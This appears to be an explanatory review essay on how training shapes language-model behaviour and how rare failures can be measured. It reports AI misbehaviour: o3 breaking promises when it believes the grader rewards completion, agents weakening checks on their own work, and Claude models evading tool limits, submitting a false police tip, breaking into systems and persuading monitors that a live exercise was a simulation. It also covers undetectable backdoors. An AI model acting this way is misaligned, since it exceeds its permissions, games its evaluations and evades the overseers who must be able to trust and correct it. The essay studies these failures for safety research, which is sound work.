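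Having many unmeasured dimensions wouldn't by itself cause training to move bad behaviour into them. Suppose that a small change $\delta$ to the weights alters a measured behaviour by $a \cdot \delta$ and an unmeasured one by $b \cdot \delta$, where $a$ and $b$ have length 1. The smallest change that raises the measured behaviour by one unit is $\delta = a$, which alters the unmeasured behaviour by $a \cdot b$, the cosine between the two directions. Between random directions in a trillion dimensions, the cosine is typically about one in a million, so the unmeasured behaviour would hardly change. For bad behaviour to move elsewhere, something has to connect the two behaviours. The link could be a shared resource, as with the coding agent, or a correlation that the model learned from text. The two could also be different ways to earn the same score, for example if a model can report fewer mistakes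 either by making fewer or by hiding them. Long training need not take the smallest change, so the calculation doesn't rule out displacement.

Africa and Irving give an example of an unwanted link between behaviours. Training a model directly to ignore cues that invite flattery can make its written reasoning a less faithful account of how it reached its answer. Imran and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, got better results by training only on high-level statistics. This constrains a coarse property of the model's responses and leaves the rest of their distribution free, so it disturbs fewer of the behaviours coupled to the target. More generally, optimising a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative.

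They propose "gentle measurement", a term they credit to Nika Haghtalab, in which developers avoid training a model against the signals they use to monitor it. Developers can still use those signals to choose between finished models, because selection applies much less optimisation pressure than training. If one training run in a hundred produced a model that fools the monitor, picking the best-looking of ten runs would select such a model at most 10% of the time. This limit does not apply to thousands of training steps against the same monitor.

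Whether a thousand dimensions are enough also depends on where a model's decisions come from. Africa and Irving consider two possibilities that Marks and colleagues (2026) distinguish. If everything that resembles a goal in a language model belongs to the character it is playing, controlling the character is enough. If some other part of the model also pursues goals, for instance by choosing which character to play, bad behaviour could bypass every correction to the character. Nobody has settled which is true, but Africa and Irving hope that low-dimensional structure will help researchers find out.

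### Further training changes the representations

The discussion so far has treated the dimensions as fixed. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked an effective dimension throughout training. They calculated it as $e^S$ from the last token's vector in the last layer across many texts, where $S$ is the entropy of the variances that also appeared in Schulte and Rügamer's work.

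During the first stage of training, on ordinary text, the effective dimension of two families of open models, OLMo and Pythia, collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. Their prediction error fell throughout. The models reproduced short phrases from their training text most closely towards the end of the growth, and their large improvement on factual questions came mostly during the later contraction.

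Li and colleagues also examined the later training stages of an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the Tülu recipe. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers, and direct preference optimisation both expanded the effective dimension of the model's representations. Both improved performance on examples like the training data but made the model less robust on others. Reinforcement learning with rewards for checkable results, such as correct answers in mathematics, compressed the representations. The model earned more reward, but its answers became less diverse.

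Another of their results suggests that the effective dimension can rise or fall without the number of behaviours doing the same. When they removed the ten directions with the most variance from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, its accuracy on science questions barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%, and with only the top fifty it was 30.8%. Most of what the model needed for these questions lay in directions that add little to the effective dimension. The same could be true of whatever governs its conduct.

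An effective dimension also doesn't measure whether the directions have moved. If variances of 8, 1 and 1 swapped places among three axes, $e^S$ would stay at 1.9 even though the main direction had turned by 90 degrees. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) comes closer to testing stability by tracking internal structures associated with particular behaviours. Supervised fine-tuning moved these structures farther from their positions in the base model than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning mostly left them where the fine-tuning had put them. Direct preference optimisation seemed to change behaviour while keeping more of what the model had inherited.

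This agrees with a finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), cited by Africa and Irving, that directions for traits such as sycophancy form early in the first stage of training and still steer the finished model. The finding is encouraging, but steering shows only that an old direction still has an effect, and new directions for the same behaviour may also have appeared. Researchers don't yet agree on how these training methods affect generalisation. *Capsule Lens* (2026) lists seemingly contradictory results. In one comparison, models memorised after supervised fine-tuning but generalised after reinforcement learning, while a later comparison found that this difference depended on the data, the optimisation settings and the model's ability.

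### A trait that the grader cannot penalise

Reinforcement learning may also add a tendency that ordinary preference data cannot cover. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

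The researchers, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task requires. If the model acts only on its developers' wishes, the first copy should be more honest than the second, whereas if it seeks reward, the second should be more honest.

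The researchers did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run that aimed at ability and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On average, 14 coding tests of morally neutral choices, such as which of two loop styles to use, showed a trend in the same direction, though it was stronger in some tests than in others. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, so the model had become more sensitive to graders in particular.

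Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models with a known target in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work. They trained three copies of an open OpenAI model to please the user, the grader or the company's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right target each time. But the documents also alter the model they are used to measure. In the early version of o3, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they made honesty more prominent, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

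More varied data may not fix reward-seeking. In the example of the equally candid answers, a developer could fix the problem by collecting pairs that differ in candour. Reward-seeking has no such fix, because a model that predicts the grader correctly gets a high reward in every situation that the grader scores. If the developers add a test for deception, the model learns that the grader rewards honesty in tests of that kind. The reward then cannot change one dimension of the model's behaviour, whether it serves the developers or the grader, however many topics the prompts cover.

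The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so this doesn't contradict the o3 result, but it means reinforcement learning of this kind doesn't always produce a reward-seeking model.

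### Varied training and general strategies

Developers often train a model on more varied tasks to stop it from relying on shortcuts that work in only one environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

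Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strategy's weight grows by 10% in each training round where it earns reward, and that reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the weight of any trick that works on only one kind of task. If all 100 rounds use the same kind of task, the trick for that task and reward-seeking grow equally, so reward-seeking stays at a thousandth of the trick's weight. If the rounds are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each trick earns reward in only ten rounds and grows 2.6-fold, while reward-seeking earns reward in all 100 and grows about 13,800-fold, ending with more than five times the weight of any trick.

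*Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in a toy model. Reward-seeking came to dominate if the training was varied enough, however rare it was at the start. The boundary between the cases where it dominated and those where it didn't was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

But doing what the developers intend also works across all kinds of task. In the invented example, it would grow 13,800-fold too, so variety would remove the narrow tricks without changing the ratio between this strategy and reward-seeking. The starting weights of the two strategies then matter a great deal. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* similarly describes how what a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. The grader's mistakes also matter a great deal. If doing what the developers intend started with ten times the weight of reward-seeking, 25 rounds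 in which the grader rewarded only reward-seeking would cancel the lead, because $1.1^{25}$ is 10.8.

Developers can therefore instil good intentions before reinforcement learning begins and look for the grader's mistakes. Africa and Irving likewise want to change where training starts instead of adding corrections at the end. They cite Minder and colleagues (2026), who wrote an assistant character into a tenth of the first-stage training documents for small models and got better results than when they introduced it later.

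### Beyond human ability

A good starting point helps only if later changes to the model are predictable. Africa and Irving's view that structure learned from human text can't stay the same past human level is plausible, but their argument doesn't fully support it. A dimension such as honesty could still apply to a much more able system, since a statement can be sincere or misleading whatever the speaker's ability. It is more doubtful that the correlations between dimensions would stay the same. Text records what honest people tend to do when they are tired, tempted or under orders, but not what an honest agent does when it runs as ten thousand copies that have to decide what to tell one another, because no human writer has been in that position. The correlations a model learned from people may not cover such situations, and further training would then have to supply new ones.

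People could not provide the training signal by comparing answers they no longer understood. Africa and Irving expect it to come from protocols in which models help to supervise other models. Some of these protocols might be sound only if the models are already roughly honest, so a stable character at human level would make more of them usable. Oversight could start by assuming such a character, but it would still be necessary.

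### When coupling helps

The links that could carry bad behaviour into unmeasured areas could also carry good behaviour there. In the earlier example, the coding agent's caution might always equal its polish because one habit of careful checking produces both. If the developers still reward only features and polish, the agent then does best with 2.67 units of features and 1.67 each of polish and caution. The utility is 2.21, close to the maximum of 2.25, so the link makes the incomplete proxy nearly harmless.

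Emergent misalignment is evidence that such links exist, and Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment with beneficial traits is evidence that developers can benefit from them. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to repeat that experiment with open models and data, and succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Training improved beneficial traits in domains that the data had left out and on general alignment tests, and it made the model harder to corrupt with prompts that assign it a bad character. The run had 100 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, for a total of 51,200 graded answers.

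With two other models, the gains were much smaller. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Either could be right, but coupling may also differ from model to model, in which case a developer can't count on it without testing.

In experiments by Hunter and colleagues, strengthening one trait improved some other traits and worsened others, which suggests that both effects occur together. A model could also improve on most outside tests and still have got worse in some way that nobody tested.

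### How to tell the two apart

An experiment would have to measure the behaviour that the data don't cover both before and after training. Otherwise, bad behaviour that training moved outside the data's coverage would look the same as bad behaviour that was already there.

Researchers could list forty traits, test an open model on all of them, and choose twenty at random for the training data to cover. Choosing at random keeps them from holding out only traits that resemble the trained ones. They would train several copies of the model for different lengths of time, give control copies the same amount of training towards something neutral, and then test the other twenty traits. If training displaces bad behaviour, the uncovered traits should become worse than in the controls, and worse still with longer training, while the covered traits keep improving. If coupling carries good behaviour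 across, the uncovered traits should improve too.

Two additions would make the result much more informative. Researchers could give trained copies the contrastive documents that Højmark and colleagues used. If a trait improved only when a copy believed the grader rewarded it, that would suggest reward-seeking rather than better character. Researchers could also add the traits outside the training data that had worsened most to that data, then repeat the procedure. If the damage shrank each time, the list of dimensions would be approaching completeness, at least for the forty traits. If it kept appearing in other traits, that would be the outcome Africa and Irving fear. Much of the material already exists, since Samyani and Jozdien have published their code, data and trained models, and vigji has published the documents and code for the reward-seeking test.

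## How much data does it take to catch rare behaviour?

An experiment on forty traits can only detect changes in traits that show up in its tests. A behaviour that appears in one answer in a million would almost certainly look absent both before and after training. This problem is separate from the number of dimensions. A single direction inside the model might control the behaviour, and one sentence might describe it, but it could still take millions of tests to notice.

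### One direction with almost no variance

Write down a 1 for every answer that shows some behaviour and a 0 for every answer that doesn't. If the behaviour appears in a share $p$ of the answers, the average of these numbers is $p$ and their variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

A behaviour that appears in half of all answers has a variance of 0.25. One that appears in one answer in ten thousand has a variance of 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller. If both behaviours shift the model's representation by the same distance in perpendicular directions, researchers who keep enough principal components for 90% of the variance will almost certainly drop the rare one. It would have to shift the representation fifty times as far as the common one to rank equally among the components. A sample of 10,000 answers also contains only about one example of the rare behaviour.

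Correlations don't help much either. Suppose half of all answers flatter the user and the rare behaviour occurs only in those answers. This is the closest link the two can have, but their correlation across answers is only 0.01, because nearly all flattering answers lack the rare behaviour. Some methods also deliberately remove rare features. Vodrahalli and colleagues, for example, dropped reasons that applied to fewer than 1% of comparisons.

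Conversely, a model's tone may depend on hundreds of features, but every answer has a tone, so we can learn a good deal about it from even a modest sample.

### Three million clean tests

If a model fails each independent test with probability $p$, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the failure rate at which a clean run has only a 5% chance, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

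$$n\log(1-p) = \log 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If $n$ tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. With 300 clean tests the limit is 1%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million clean tests. If one of the tests fails, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$.

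A failure rate of one in a million would still produce about a thousand failures over a billion uses. To be 95% confident that a billion uses will produce fewer than one failure on average, a developer would need to run three billion tests without a failure. That number doesn't depend on how many dimensions the model's behaviour has.

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in tests and in comparable real situations, using long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six handled these worse in tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right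 and in the other if it was wrong. These tests made the models look less safe than they were in use, but another test could make a model look safer than it is.

Comparisons are even less efficient than tests. A pair of answers provides information about a behaviour only if exactly one of them shows it, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$. When the behaviour's rate $p$ is one in a million, a million pairs contain about two useful ones. Learning the behaviour's weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 useful pairs even under good conditions, or 200 million pairs in total. Ten useful pairs might be enough to show that people reject the behaviour, but collecting them would still take five million pairs. Annotators also make mistakes. If they pick the wrong answer in 5% of pairs, a million pairs contain 50,000 wrong labels, which can make the evidence from two useful pairs hard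 to detect.

### Twenty conditions at once

A behaviour may be rare because it needs several things to be true together. A coding agent might hide an error only if the agent caused it, the task has run for hours, nobody is watching and a deadline is close. If a failure needs $k$ independent yes-or-no conditions, each of which holds half the time, a random test meets all of them with probability

$$\frac{1}{2^k}.$$

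That is about one in a thousand for ten conditions, one in a million for twenty and one in a billion for thirty.

Such a failure can be described in about 160 bits, or 20 bytes, which is enough to pick out twenty conditions from a list of a thousand and say whether each must be true or false. If the agent fails whenever the conditions hold, a single failing case is enough to identify all twenty. A tester can change each of the thousand conditions in turn and see which changes make the failure disappear. That takes a thousand tests, whereas finding the first failure by random sampling takes about a million.

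Real conditions are rarely independent. For example, people are more likely to leave a long task unattended than a short one, so long, unattended tasks may be much more common than the formula predicts. They may also be more common in use than in testing, if testers mostly write short tasks and watch the results.

### A failure that efficient testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that testing can fail completely if the person who trained the model is dishonest. Their theorem concerns classifiers, such as a program that decides whether a bank should grant a loan. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get whatever decision they want by slightly changing the input.

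They show that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and that submitting inputs and looking at the outputs (black-box testing) won't reveal it. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can feasibly forge without the secret key.

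For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result under other cryptographic assumptions, that even someone with all the weights and the training data can't tell whether there is a backdoor. They suggest making backdoors harmless instead of trying to detect them, for example by adding random noise to every input. This works only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can plan around it.

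None of this is a reason to expect ordinary training to produce an equally well-hidden failure by accident. But it means that a clean test record, however long, can't guarantee good behaviour on every input unless we also assume something about how the model was made.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only success or failure doesn't show how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will probably look safe on the first try, but it is riskier than one that gets a harmful answer once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used these small probabilities to predict failures that had not yet happened.

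They call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$. If the behaviour is a specific output, the model's own word probabilities give $p$ directly, without a million attempts. They convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The mathematics of extreme values suggests that, for large $n$,

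$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it to larger $n$.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore divides $-\log p$ for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to about 1.8, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

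Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

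They also wrote 100,000 instructions for an assistant and measured how often each led the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in these cases. They warn that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

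The method is untested at the scale where developers would use it. The largest extrapolation tested was by a factor of a thousand, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses is a factor of a million. The test prompts also came from the same source as the prompts they represented, but real attackers adapt to the model.

The method also needs risk to build up gradually. In the example with twenty conditions, the best of a thousand random prompts would typically meet about 17 of them. If each condition raises the probability of failure a little, prompts that meet many conditions will have visibly higher scores, and the line will point towards the failure. If the failure can occur only when all twenty conditions hold, the ten highest scores will give no sign of it.

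### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions its Claude models should not have taken on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact.

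Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes one incident. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form, saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, who didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

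Anthropic found these cases by looking at its own evaluations and internal use. To estimate a failure rate from them, one would need to know how many tasks gave Claude a similar opportunity and what share of the failures the search caught. That share matters even when a search finds nothing. If a search catches a share $s$ of failures, $n$ records in which it finds none limit the failure rate to about $3/(sn)$, so a search that misses nine failures in ten needs ten times as many records for the same limit as one that catches every failure.

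Researchers can estimate a rate when they choose the records first and then examine all of them. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, did this with about 8,600 real sessions of coding agents, using a language model to judge each one. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its work without permission. Among 3,671 sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the rate rounded to 0.0%, which means at most one case. Even if there were no cases, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,200, by the rule of three.

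### Searching for failures

Developers can search for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up. If each of the twenty conditions noticeably raises the risk, they can try the thousand candidates one at a time and keep those that make the model behave worse. That takes roughly a thousand measurements instead of a million tests. Searching is better than random sampling if individual conditions have noticeable effects or developers can guess the conditions, but not otherwise.

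Anthropic had trouble anticipating the conditions that led to four earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

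Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 records. The fourth was in a set of records that this scan missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as severe. That is one incident per 120 million records, but the rate is low mainly because the circumstances were rare, so we can infer very little about the models from it. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

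A successful search shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is or why it happens. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler problem in *Propensity Inference*. The first versions of their scenarios typically produced no cases of models acting against their users' wishes, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared.

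Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a model is threatened with replacement, adjust it until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because the researchers tuned every other detail with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this distortion by testing each change on randomly chosen versions of a scenario and randomly chosen models.

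Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of the records from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to trust a search that finds little rare behaviour.

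### Weighting by harm

A rare failure can matter more than a common one, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends that safety tests measure the severity of harm as well as its likelihood. But weighting failures by severity doesn't make rare ones easier to detect. Suppose one behaviour does one unit of harm in every use and another does a million units once in a million uses, so they do equal harm on average. In 10,000 tests, the second has a 99% chance of not appearing, and its measured harm is then zero whatever the weight. In training, a large weight on the two useful pairs in a million also magnifies any mistake in their labels.

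Severity is more useful for deciding where to test. Suppose that one use in 10,000 gives an agent access to a hospital's live database, and that the agent wrongly deletes records in 1% of those uses. The overall rate is one in a million, so random testing would take about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Testing only on hospital databases would take about 300.

This saving depends on people recognising the dangerous settings beforehand, and on the harm being concentrated there. People listing such settings would probably include hospital databases, but they might well miss a web form for tips about old murders.

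### From common cases to rare ones

Developers would need far less data if good behaviour in common cases carried over to rare ones. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. If the same tendency leads a model to evade a limit on fetching pages and to break into a server, developers can measure and correct it using the mild cases, which are presumably far more common. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

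For this to work, the same disposition has to govern the common and the rare cases, and the common cases have to distinguish it from other dispositions. Suppose that one model is always honest and another is honest only when somebody could check. If nobody could check in one case in a million, a million training examples contain about one that separates the two. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions fit any training set and differ elsewhere. Which one a model learns depends on the biases that come from its design and training.

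Jagadeesh and colleagues found that training on health conversations improved behaviour in other areas, which is evidence that dispositions can carry over. But their tests measured behaviour common enough to score, so the results can't show what happens in one case in a million.

### When one error is too many

Most guarantees about learning concern averages. UK AISI notes that continuing to train a model on the situations it meets limits only its average error, so single errors can still occur. Some proposed methods of oversight, in which models debate each other's answers, come with a proof that a property such as honesty holds in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of cases. Over $N$ independent uses, the chance of at least one failure is then as high as

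$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

Keeping the chance of even one failure below 1% over a billion uses requires a failure rate $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-11}$, and confirming that rate by testing would take 300 billion tests without a failure. A guarantee about the average error rate is enough when errors are small and people can correct them. A thousand bad restaurant recommendations among a billion do little damage, but a model with a thousand chances to copy itself out of its developer's control might do damage that nobody could undo.

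An average failure rate also depends on which cases it includes. An attacker who finds one failing prompt can send it every time and get a failure rate of 100%. Errors across copies of a model can be far from independent, because the copies share the same weights and a situation that makes one fail may make thousands fail at once.

UK AISI therefore also asks how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining share of cases. One way is to have a second system monitor the first. If the model fails once in a million uses and the monitor independently misses 1% of failures, one use in 100 million ends in an undetected failure. But the model and the monitor may fail for the same reason. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they, like the model, accepted its argument that it was in a simulation.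 Monitors that watch and block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. That precaution doesn't require knowing how often the model fails.
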